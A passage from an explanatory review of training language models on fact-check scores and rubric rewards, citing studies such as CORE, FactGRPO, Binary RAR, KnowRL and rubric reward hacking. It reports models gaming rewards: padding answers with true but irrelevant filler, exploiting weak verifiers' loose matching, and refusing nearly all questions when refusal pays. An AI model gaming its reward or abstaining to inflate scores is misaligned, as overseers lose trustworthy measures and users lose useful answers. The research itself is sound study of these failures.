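OpenFC was trained on other claims from the first three benchmarks, which helps to explain its lead on them. On health and climate claims, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with search than without it. These results are not encouraging for advice, which often depends on this kind of contested or incomplete evidence. However, the test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because OpenFC could not open professional fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim.

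Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a checker tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of unsupported claims that checkers wrongly accept. On a benchmark with human labels, SAFE accepted 65.6% of them, VeriScore 50.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without searching, 42.1%. The team's own checker, EAVer, did best of those tested but still accepted 35.9%. It groups claims about the same subject and searches only when it is unsure of one, so it needs about three searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. Zheng and colleagues also report results on a second benchmark, but *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains that its labels come from VeriScore, so those results measure agreement with another automated checker.

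If about 94 of every 100 claims are true, a checker can accept half of the unsupported ones and still have about 97% of the claims it accepts be true. The share of true claims may fall if training rewards a model for any claim that passes the check.

### Raising the score without improving the answer

Filler raises scores on real checkers as well as in invented examples. For *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a few biographies that stated only the obvious and others that repeated easy facts in new words. They had a model produce more of each kind and trained two models to imitate them, without using any factuality score as a reward. Under FActScore, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's factual precision was 54.0% for normal biographies, 83.0% for obvious ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. Under SAFE, Mistral's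 score also rose, from 61.7% for normal biographies to 84.8% for obvious ones.

The team also falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies and then appended filler sentences. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, is a filter that sits between extraction and verification. It first gives each claim *c* a weight,

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | *h*),

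where *h* is something obvious about the subject, such as "this is a person who exists". A separate model estimates how probable the claim is given *h*. Core tries several obvious statements and keeps the lowest weight, so a claim has to be surprising in the light of all of them. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01 and one that is 5% likely gets about 3. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. "She won a medal" and "she won an Olympic medal" can't both count, for example. Precision is then the supported share of the claims that remain.

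With Core, Mistral's FActScore fell slightly for normal biographies, from 54.0% to 49.6%, but dropped to 36.2% for obvious ones and 21.9% for repetitive ones. GPT-2's score for obvious biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%.

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that Core stops every such trick. For advice, the main gap is that a surprising claim need not be useful. An obscure date from the history of labour law would easily pass the filter but would not help the charity's director. Core can also take relevance into account, but the score then depends on another model's judgement.

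The verifier in these tests was a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current ones. But a better verifier would not guard against filler claims, because they are true and an accurate checker should accept them.

An answer can also score well by exploiting the verifier's mistakes. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) studied programs that score a summary against its source document. It took a phrase common in high-scoring summaries, "the document discusses", and added it to other summaries. The phrase states no fact, but it raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on most of the specialised metrics, about as much as correcting real errors did. On four metrics, the phrase alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. In one example, chosen for effect, adding it raised the score of a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to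 0.49. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was barely affected when asked to judge the same summaries, so this phrase would probably not work on the checkers of 2026. However, training can find other phrases without anyone thinking of them first.

### Counting dangerous errors more heavily

Most of these scores count every claim equally. A wrong turnover figure from another employer might do the charity little damage, but the charity could lose a contract if its director acted on a false claim that the funder allows the helpline to close on Fridays.

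*VetScore*, the checker for veterinary answers, weights each claim by the harm that would follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A language model rates this from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to the patient. The score is

1 − Σ *w*<sup>*p*</sup>(1 − *v*) / Σ *w*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *w* is the harm rating and *v* is 1 if the cited excerpts support the claim and 0 if they do not. The exponent *p* is 2.426, which gives the most dangerous claims half of the total weight when all five levels are equally common. A claim rated 5 therefore counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. If an answer contains nine harmless supported claims and one unsupported drug dose, its ordinary precision is 90%, but its weighted score is only about 15%. Filler claims should be harmless in most cases, so the weighting also makes them a poor way to hide a dangerous error.

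The veterinary annotators agreed less about harm than about whether excerpts supported a claim. Their agreement was 0.46 on harm and 0.62 on support, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Weighting by harm also added little in the paper's comparison with experts. With Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted score for each passage had a correlation of 0.760 with a score computed from the experts' ratings, compared with 0.770 when harm was ignored. The weights clearly helped only in estimating the total unsupported risk in a passage, where they raised the correlation from 0.666 to 0.740.

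*VetScore* checks claims only against the excerpts that an answer cites. It does not look for omissions, so it does not penalize an answer for leaving out a dangerous drug interaction.

### What the documents bring in

The label on the turnover claim depends on the trial's report, so the score includes information about the world from documents. But a wrong turnover figure gets the correct label only if the search engine ranks the report highly enough, the extract includes the correct figure, and the verifier relies on the text rather than its prior assumptions.

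The last condition doesn't always hold. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini articles altered to contradict well-known facts, each with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true but didn't match it. The model should have scored the matching summary higher, but it scored the true one higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the summary that didn't match higher in only 0.2%. The model's prior knowledge was correct in this experiment, but when a new study overturns an old result, the same bias would favour the outdated claim.

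A source that supports a claim can also be wrong, outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore built a checker that looks beyond the sources a research report cites. It uses the whole report as context, searches the wider literature and generates follow-up questions about each document it finds. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE.

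Building that benchmark showed how unreliable even expert labels can be. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid among them some claims that the team already knew to be correct or incorrect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four in five contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed about a quarter to a half of the errors. When they reviewed the evidence that AI checkers had offered against the existing labels, their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%.

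That procedure works because there is a literature for both sides to cite. For the charity's six hours of meetings there isn't one.

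## Training a model on its fact-check score

A developer can also train a model on its fact-check score. The model can then raise its score in several ways, only some of which would improve its advice to the charity's director.

### From stored pairs to fresh answers

The first methods trained on stored pairs of answers. FactTune, introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), samples several answers to each question, scores them, and applies preference training (DPO) to every pair whose scores differ. One version scores answers with FActScore, and another uses the model's own confidence, which requires no documents. The paper also used GPT-3.5 to check whether each fact was relevant to the question, since a model could become more accurate while becoming less helpful.

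*FLAME* (2024) applied the same idea to biographies. A model wrote ten biographies of each person, and in each of the 45 possible pairs, the one with the higher FActScore was marked as better. Ties were discarded. FLAME also changed the supervised stage before preference training, where a model learns to imitate example answers. For factual questions, it used the model's own answers as examples, because imitating facts that a model doesn't know can teach it to make facts up.

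Both methods score their answers before training starts, so those answers become less like the model's current ones as training proceeds. Online RL avoids this by scoring new answers at every step, but it can also reinforce new ways of raising the score.

### A reward with three parts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used online RL to train a model to write long factual answers. They had found that models trained by RL to reason about mathematics and code were less accurate when writing such answers. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that reasoning training.

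Speed was an obstacle, because VeriScore, their fact-checker, took about two minutes per answer. By running its steps in parallel, they cut this to under five seconds. They then gave each answer the reward

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*w*,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the evidence supports. The value of *w* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

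The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and discourages very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 1/2 on the first term, while one with 50 true claims scores 50/51, or about 0.98. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of passing the check is greater than *F*/(*T* + 1).

Suppose a reply to the charity's director contains 25 claims, 20 of them supported. The first term is 20/26, or 0.769, so the model gains by adding any claim with more than a 77% chance of passing and by leaving out claims with a lower chance. Leaving out the less likely claims makes the reply more accurate, but the reward for adding likely ones encourages filler, because it is the same whatever the claim is about.

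If the model adds 20 true filler claims about the history of labour law, the term rises by just over 0.100, to 40/46, or 0.870. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave the relevance term a weight of 0.1, so the padded reply scores slightly higher even if the judge stops preferring it. With the larger of the two weights they tried for detail, λ = 0.1, the padding adds another 0.067.

### What the model learned from each version

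The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 synthetic questions. For each of 3,000 questions, the model wrote ten answers and learned to imitate the most precise one. The team used the rest for RL, sampling four answers per question. The win rate in the table below is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

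| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

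Rewarding detail raised precision by almost five points, even though more detail should normally lower precision by making the model draw on facts it knows less well. But the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the answers included more statements that were true but general and had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

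The models in these runs therefore gamed the reward by giving irrelevant answers rather than short ones. Even when precision was the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, as expected, since the formula penalises very short answers.

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, which is good evidence that most of the gain in precision didn't depend on going off topic. The result is sensitive to how the terms are weighted, since the win rate fell below 50% again with ten times the weight on detail (last row).

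RL accounts for only part of the gain in precision. The supervised stage alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, and preference training on stored pairs then raised it to 67.8%, almost the same as RL. The preference-trained model had a win rate of only 37.8%, but its training did not reward relevance. It is fairer to compare it with RL on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, about a third of RL's lead in win rate over preference training came from scoring fresh answers, and the rest came from rewarding relevance.

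Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to avoid grading the model with the same scorer used to train it. They trained with a Llama judge and a fast version of VeriScore, then tested with GPT-4o and the original VeriScore. Changing scorers guards against quirks of a particular model, but both versions of VeriScore give full credit to irrelevant claims. The team also acknowledges that no humans checked the results.

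### Rewarding only answers without a detected error

Another way to discourage filler is to stop giving partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

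Under this rule, one detected error loses the reward no matter how many true statements the answer contains, so leaving claims out can improve the chance of earning it. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of passing, an answer with 50 claims earns the reward about 61% of the time, and an answer with five claims earns it about 95% of the time.

The next table gives both rewards for versions of the reply to the charity's director, assuming the verifiers make no mistakes. It shows only the first term of the three-part reward.

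| Version of the reply | *F*/(*T* + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 supported claims and 5 contradicted ones | 0.77 | 0 |
| The same with 20 true filler claims | 0.87 | 0 |
| Only the 20 supported claims | 0.95 | 1 |
| Only 5 of the supported claims | 0.83 | 1 |
| 20 supported claims and 5 inventions that no document mentions | 0.77 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show the drawback of the simpler rule, which is that missing evidence counts in the answer's favour. If a model invents a funder's rule that lets the charity's helpline close on Fridays, and no retrieved page covers the funder's rules, the reply keeps its full reward. VeriScore makes the opposite mistake and treats a true claim about the charity's own calendars as unsupported. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) takes a middle course, scoring each sentence in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence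 implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither.

Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping training questions for which they found fewer than three documents. They also tested the models by a stricter rule than in training, counting a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. Invented claims that no document contradicts would have lowered the test results, so they can't explain the gains.

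The gains were large. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers on two datasets and the model's score on AlpacaEval, the benchmark of open-ended requests.

| Reward | Biography (unsupported, %) | WildHallucination (unsupported, %) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
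| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction gives the fall for Biography alone, from 76.2% to 45.8%. Its main results also give the fall in the average over Biography and WildHallucination, from 61.9% to 37.5%.

On WildHallucination, VeriScore and Binary RAR did equally well as rewards. They differed much more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore-trained model lost 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that this model wrote vaguer, more superficial answers. However, they describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also found that rewarding precision alone lowered the win rate. The comparison therefore shows that Binary RAR preserves general quality better than plain precision does, but not that it beats the three-part reward.

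Two other designs that were tested help to explain why Binary RAR works. One kept the lenient treatment of missing evidence but rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the model responded with true statements that were less relevant. Another had the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, and the model learned which styles of answer the verifier rated highly. The reward seems to have to be all-or-nothing as well as lenient, because the model can raise its score by accumulating any partial credit.

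Binary RAR taught the model which of its answers were likely to fail a check against the documents, but little or nothing new about the world. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. When it could decline, the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of the total to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%.

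People seeking advice benefit a lot when a model admits what it doesn't know. A director who is told "I don't know how turnover changes after the first year" can look elsewhere, while one who is given an invented figure probably won't. But if training makes the model too cautious, it will leave out things the director needed to hear.

### Raising precision by writing less

A model can learn to make fewer claims in long answers while still making almost as many correct ones. After training with Binary RAR, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

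This result depended on limiting how much training changed the model's behaviour. RL usually does this with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Tripling the weight prevented this. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their ten tests of general ability. Binary RAR does not itself reward completeness, so it needs these other limits to keep answers informative.

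*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of excessive caution. The researchers wanted the model to state as much as possible of what it had already learned, and nothing else. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important ones that passed. They also trained a small model to estimate whether a claim was true. During RL, the reward could combine three quantities: the share of the checklist that an answer covered, its accuracy on the items it addressed, and the average estimated truth of its claims. All runs also included small rewards for general quality, format and length.

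The results below are for LongWiki, a benchmark of long factual answers, and the win rates are for LongFact, another such benchmark.

| Factual reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Estimated truth only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and estimated truth, equal weight | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 |

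Rewarding estimated truth alone produced by far the highest precision but cut recall by almost half. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen the model that left out the most. On Factory, a harder set of questions, that model's win rate was 15.3%.

The same study tested FActScore as the main reward, starting from a model that had already learned to reason. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.532 to 0.647, but the win rates on LongFact and Factory were only about 30%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised the win rates to 70.3% and 61.5%. This seems to contradict the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose model's win rate fell when they rewarded detail. A likely explanation is that the FActScore-trained model was writing too little, so more claims helped, while their model was already writing more than before and filled the extra space with generalities.

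The checklist is a sensible way to discourage omissions, because a model can't cover a listed fact by adding just any true sentence. But Li and colleagues build the list from the model's own answers. If none of the eight sampled answers mentions that four-day-week trials usually last only a few months, the reward for coverage won't encourage the model to mention it. The team accepts this limit because it wanted the model to express its knowledge honestly, not to learn new facts.

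### Labelling the steps of the reasoning

The model can also learn to judge each step of its reasoning before deciding whether to use it. *Only Say What You Know* teaches this with a method called calibration-aware generation. VeriScore first checks the claims in each step. If the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, the step gets the label "reliable", and otherwise "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. Training on 5,000 such examples teaches the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer itself. In a second stage, smaller models also learn from a larger model's feedback on their output.

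With the first stage alone, Qwen3-8B's average precision across five benchmarks rose from 60.2% to 70.8%. Recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%, but VeriScore's combined measure of the two rose from 65.6 to 69.1. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter.

The labels influence the answers. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" at random made the model write longer answers, and the reverse change made them shorter. A developer can therefore inspect the labels for useful information that a single reward doesn't provide, such as whether a model marked its own step about long-term turnover as unreliable.

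However, VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model that learned to reproduce VeriScore's errors would still score well. For example, VeriScore may label reasoning "unreliable" for using the director's own figure for avoidable meetings, because no web page confirms that figure.

### An attempt to reproduce five methods

Nearly all of these gains come from the teams that invented the methods. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them. One was FLAME, and another was the three-part reward, which they call FactGRPO. The other three were

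- FactAlign, which trains on stored answers and marks whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable,
- KnowRL, which applies RL to short questions with known answers and checks the facts in the reasoning,
- FAITH, which tells the model in the prompt whether it probably knows the answer.

None of the five reproduced in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
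| FLAME: gain in biography precision over ordinary preference training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in *F*<sub>1</sub>@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
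| FAITH without its retrieval stage: average gain in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In the table, FLAME's factual advantage was smaller after retraining, and its claim not to reduce helpfulness did not hold up, although the team had to use other models in place of FLAME's unreleased reward models. FactAlign did not improve when retrained, but the retraining left out a set of general preference data, and the method had also failed to improve without that data in the original paper.

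FactAlign's released model did better, making 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model it started from on 190 questions. It also kept its advantage when Wikipedia replaced web search as the source of evidence. This is the study's best sign that such training can work.

KnowRL's results show how abstention can inflate an accuracy score that covers only the questions a model attempts. On 500 questions, the share the model refused rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The number it answered correctly fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35).

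KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from an attempt, so refusing earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of the team's five training runs with this incentive, refusals reached 97% to 100%. In the fifth, which used the paper's own learning rate after an initial supervised stage, the model refused only 0.2% of questions.

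### The comparison on common ground

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared the results on the same four tests. Almost no scores improved significantly. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but it had learned to answer in about three words and made 0.4 supported claims per biography. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in *F*<sub>1</sub>@20 on biographies when irrelevant claims were excluded. That gain was statistically significant, but not when the number of claims needed for full recall went from 20 to 23.

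The team then asked a language model which supported claims were irrelevant to the question. It flagged such claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In a first run without the relevance term, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it knew nothing about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 from the precision term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67.

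The study calls this reward hacking, and the reward does rise with the number of filler claims. But the model wrote about as much filler before training as after. The average biography contained 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims before FactGRPO and 1.1 after. For the general questions of Alpaca-Fact, the average answer contained 4.0 before and 4.4 after. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already seen a model learn to add filler, but this short training run did not show the same.

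Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to test the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims and erred mostly by rejecting supported ones. They disagreed with each other on 22% of the verdicts about evidence, so the human labels were uncertain too. The language model was also too strict about relevance. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The share of filler is therefore probably an overestimate, and so is the loss of precision after removing irrelevant claims, which was 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact.

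The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method did. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Even with the same evidence, two runs of the claim extractor returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

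These are serious problems for a score that is supposed to represent the truth. If changing the source moves the score by 20 points, a developer needs to know much more than the size of a reported three-point gain to interpret it.

### How far the negative results reach

The new study is weakest as a test of the three-part reward. Its RL run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose, so the run can't show what happens when a model learns to raise it. Amatya and colleagues say that the run tests what a tenth of the training budget can achieve, rather than the method itself.

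The short run doesn't explain everything, however. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported a gain of 10.9 points from the supervised stage, before any RL. Amatya and colleagues used the released data for that stage and found no gain (35.3% against 35.1% on biographies, and 61.6% against 61.8% on Alpaca-Fact). This may be partly because their final model used the required reasoning format in only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers. A developer who follows the published recipe could easily have the same problem.

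*Only Say What You Know*, from another group, also reports much smaller gains. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RL, once with the VeriScore reward and once with Binary RAR, as baselines for their own method. Average precision rose from 60.2% to 60.3% with VeriScore and to 62.7% with Binary RAR, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had cut unsupported claims by more than 20 points with either reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, precision stayed the same but recall rose from 67.7% to about 81%, so the models made more supported claims and more unsupported ones. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

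Enough well-tuned training on a fact-check score can probably make a small model write fewer unsupported claims. Several teams measured large drops, some under stricter rules or with different verifiers from those used in training, and FactAlign's released model passed an outside test. It is very uncertain how much another developer should expect to gain. The evidence that answers become more useful is even weaker, because it comes mainly from judges, which may rate a fluent answer highly even when it leaves things out.

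All these experiments also concentrate on questions that ask for facts. FLAME classifies each request and applies its factual reward only to those classified as fact-based. The rest get an ordinary preference reward. When Amatya and colleagues ran FLAME's classifier on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, it labeled 253 as fact-based. A question like the director's, which mixes turnover figures with a decision about how long callers should wait, could be classified either way, and a factual reward would cover only the turnover figures.

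## Scoring advice against a list of criteria

Developers often use a *rubric* when they also want to reward the recommendation to the charity's director or the warnings that should come with it. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually for one question, and a verifier checks the reply against each criterion. A rubric can penalise omissions, unlike a list of extracted claims.

### From criteria to a reward

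*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics, averaging 7.5 criteria each, for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models received a reference answer to each question and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. One essential criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 mEq, the cautious dose in the reference answer, although the standard formula gives 780 mEq.

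The example rubric below is for the director's question and includes the marks a verifier would give two invented replies. Reply A is short and warns that the trials were brief. Reply B is longer and more encouraging, but it leaves out the warning.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the trials were too short to show whether staff stay for three years | 5 | Yes | No |
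| Explains how callers would get help on the fifth day | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a turnover figure from a trial | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests consulting the staff first | 2 | No | Yes |
| Invents facts about the charity | −4 | No | No |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such marks into a reward with the formula

*R* = [Σ<sub>*w*>0</sub> *wg* + Σ<sub>*w*<0</sub> |*w*|(1 − *g*)] / Σ|*w*|,

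where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A reply therefore earns credit for having the good features and for avoiding the bad one. Reply A gets (5 + 4 + 4)/18, or 72%. Reply B gets (4 + 3 + 2 + 4)/18, which is also 72%. It has made up for the missing warning, the thing the director most needed to know, with two easier points.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having a judge see the whole list and give the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it makes it harder to see what the rating was based on.

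The verifier in these systems normally reads the reply and the criteria without searching for evidence. Any turnover figure, true or false, would satisfy the third criterion above. A criterion that asked for the figure of 57% would catch a wrong number, but only because its author had looked the number up. The verifier's factual checks therefore rely mostly on what the author put in the rubric and what the verifier already knows.

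### The case for rubrics

Experts can put a lot of their judgment into a list of criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known set of rubrics for advice, contains 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and Gunjal and colleagues put the number of clinician-written criteria at 48,000. These criteria record what a doctor thinks matters in a particular case, such as whether the reply sends someone to hospital clearly enough, which a document search would not supply. The survey also found the detail useful for identifying models' weaknesses. Average scores had doubled within a year, but the models of 2025 were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. An outside expert quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release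 of HealthBench* called physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

Rubrics also did well as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues reported that training on rubrics, rather than on a judge's plain rating, gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test GPQA. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

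| What the model learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and giving it both helped more than either alone. So a rubric helps partly by giving the judge the content of the expert's answer. Nobody has a reference answer to the charity's question, so the fourth row is probably the fairest guide to what a developer could expect.

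The HealthBench gains are less certain than they look, because in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the rewards during training and also graded the test answers. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how far a model learns to exploit its verifier's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. They trained on each subject twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three then frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap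 between the training score and the panel's score therefore comes from the verifier.

Some of the rise in the training score is real improvement. To separate out the rest, the team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

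exploitation rate = Σ*wNJ* / Σ*wN*,

where *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the first, the rate is 50%.

| Training run | Verifier's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
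| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel did not confirm about two thirds of the model's apparent gains. Training a larger model didn't help, as versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine. HealthBench scores, which a separate model graded, were consistent with the panel's judgments. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while with the strong verifier it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

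The team had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- The verifier accepted part of a compound criterion (36.0%). If a criterion asks how the helpline will run on the fifth day and what that will cost, a reply about rotas alone might pass.
- It treated something implied as if the reply had stated it (34.6%). A reply that calls the evidence "early" might get credit for saying that the trials lasted six months.
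- It matched too loosely (29.4%). A paragraph on retention in general might count as an answer about the third year.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Some look preventable if each criterion states one explicit requirement.

The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 criterion-level labels from experts in each field, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because they require the panel's rejection to be unanimous. That is reasonable for the weak verifier, but the strong one matches human experts as well as the panel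 does, so some of its 15–28% exploitation rate may be the panel's own mistakes.

### A warning sign that needs no verifier

Three frontier models are expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal that comes from the trained model alone, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and sampled ten answers to each question. They then computed how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

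Δ = average of (ℓ<sub>without</sub> − ℓ<sub>with</sub>),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. If it is −0.4 early in training and −0.2 later, the model has come closer to writing unprompted what it would write if someone showed it the criteria.

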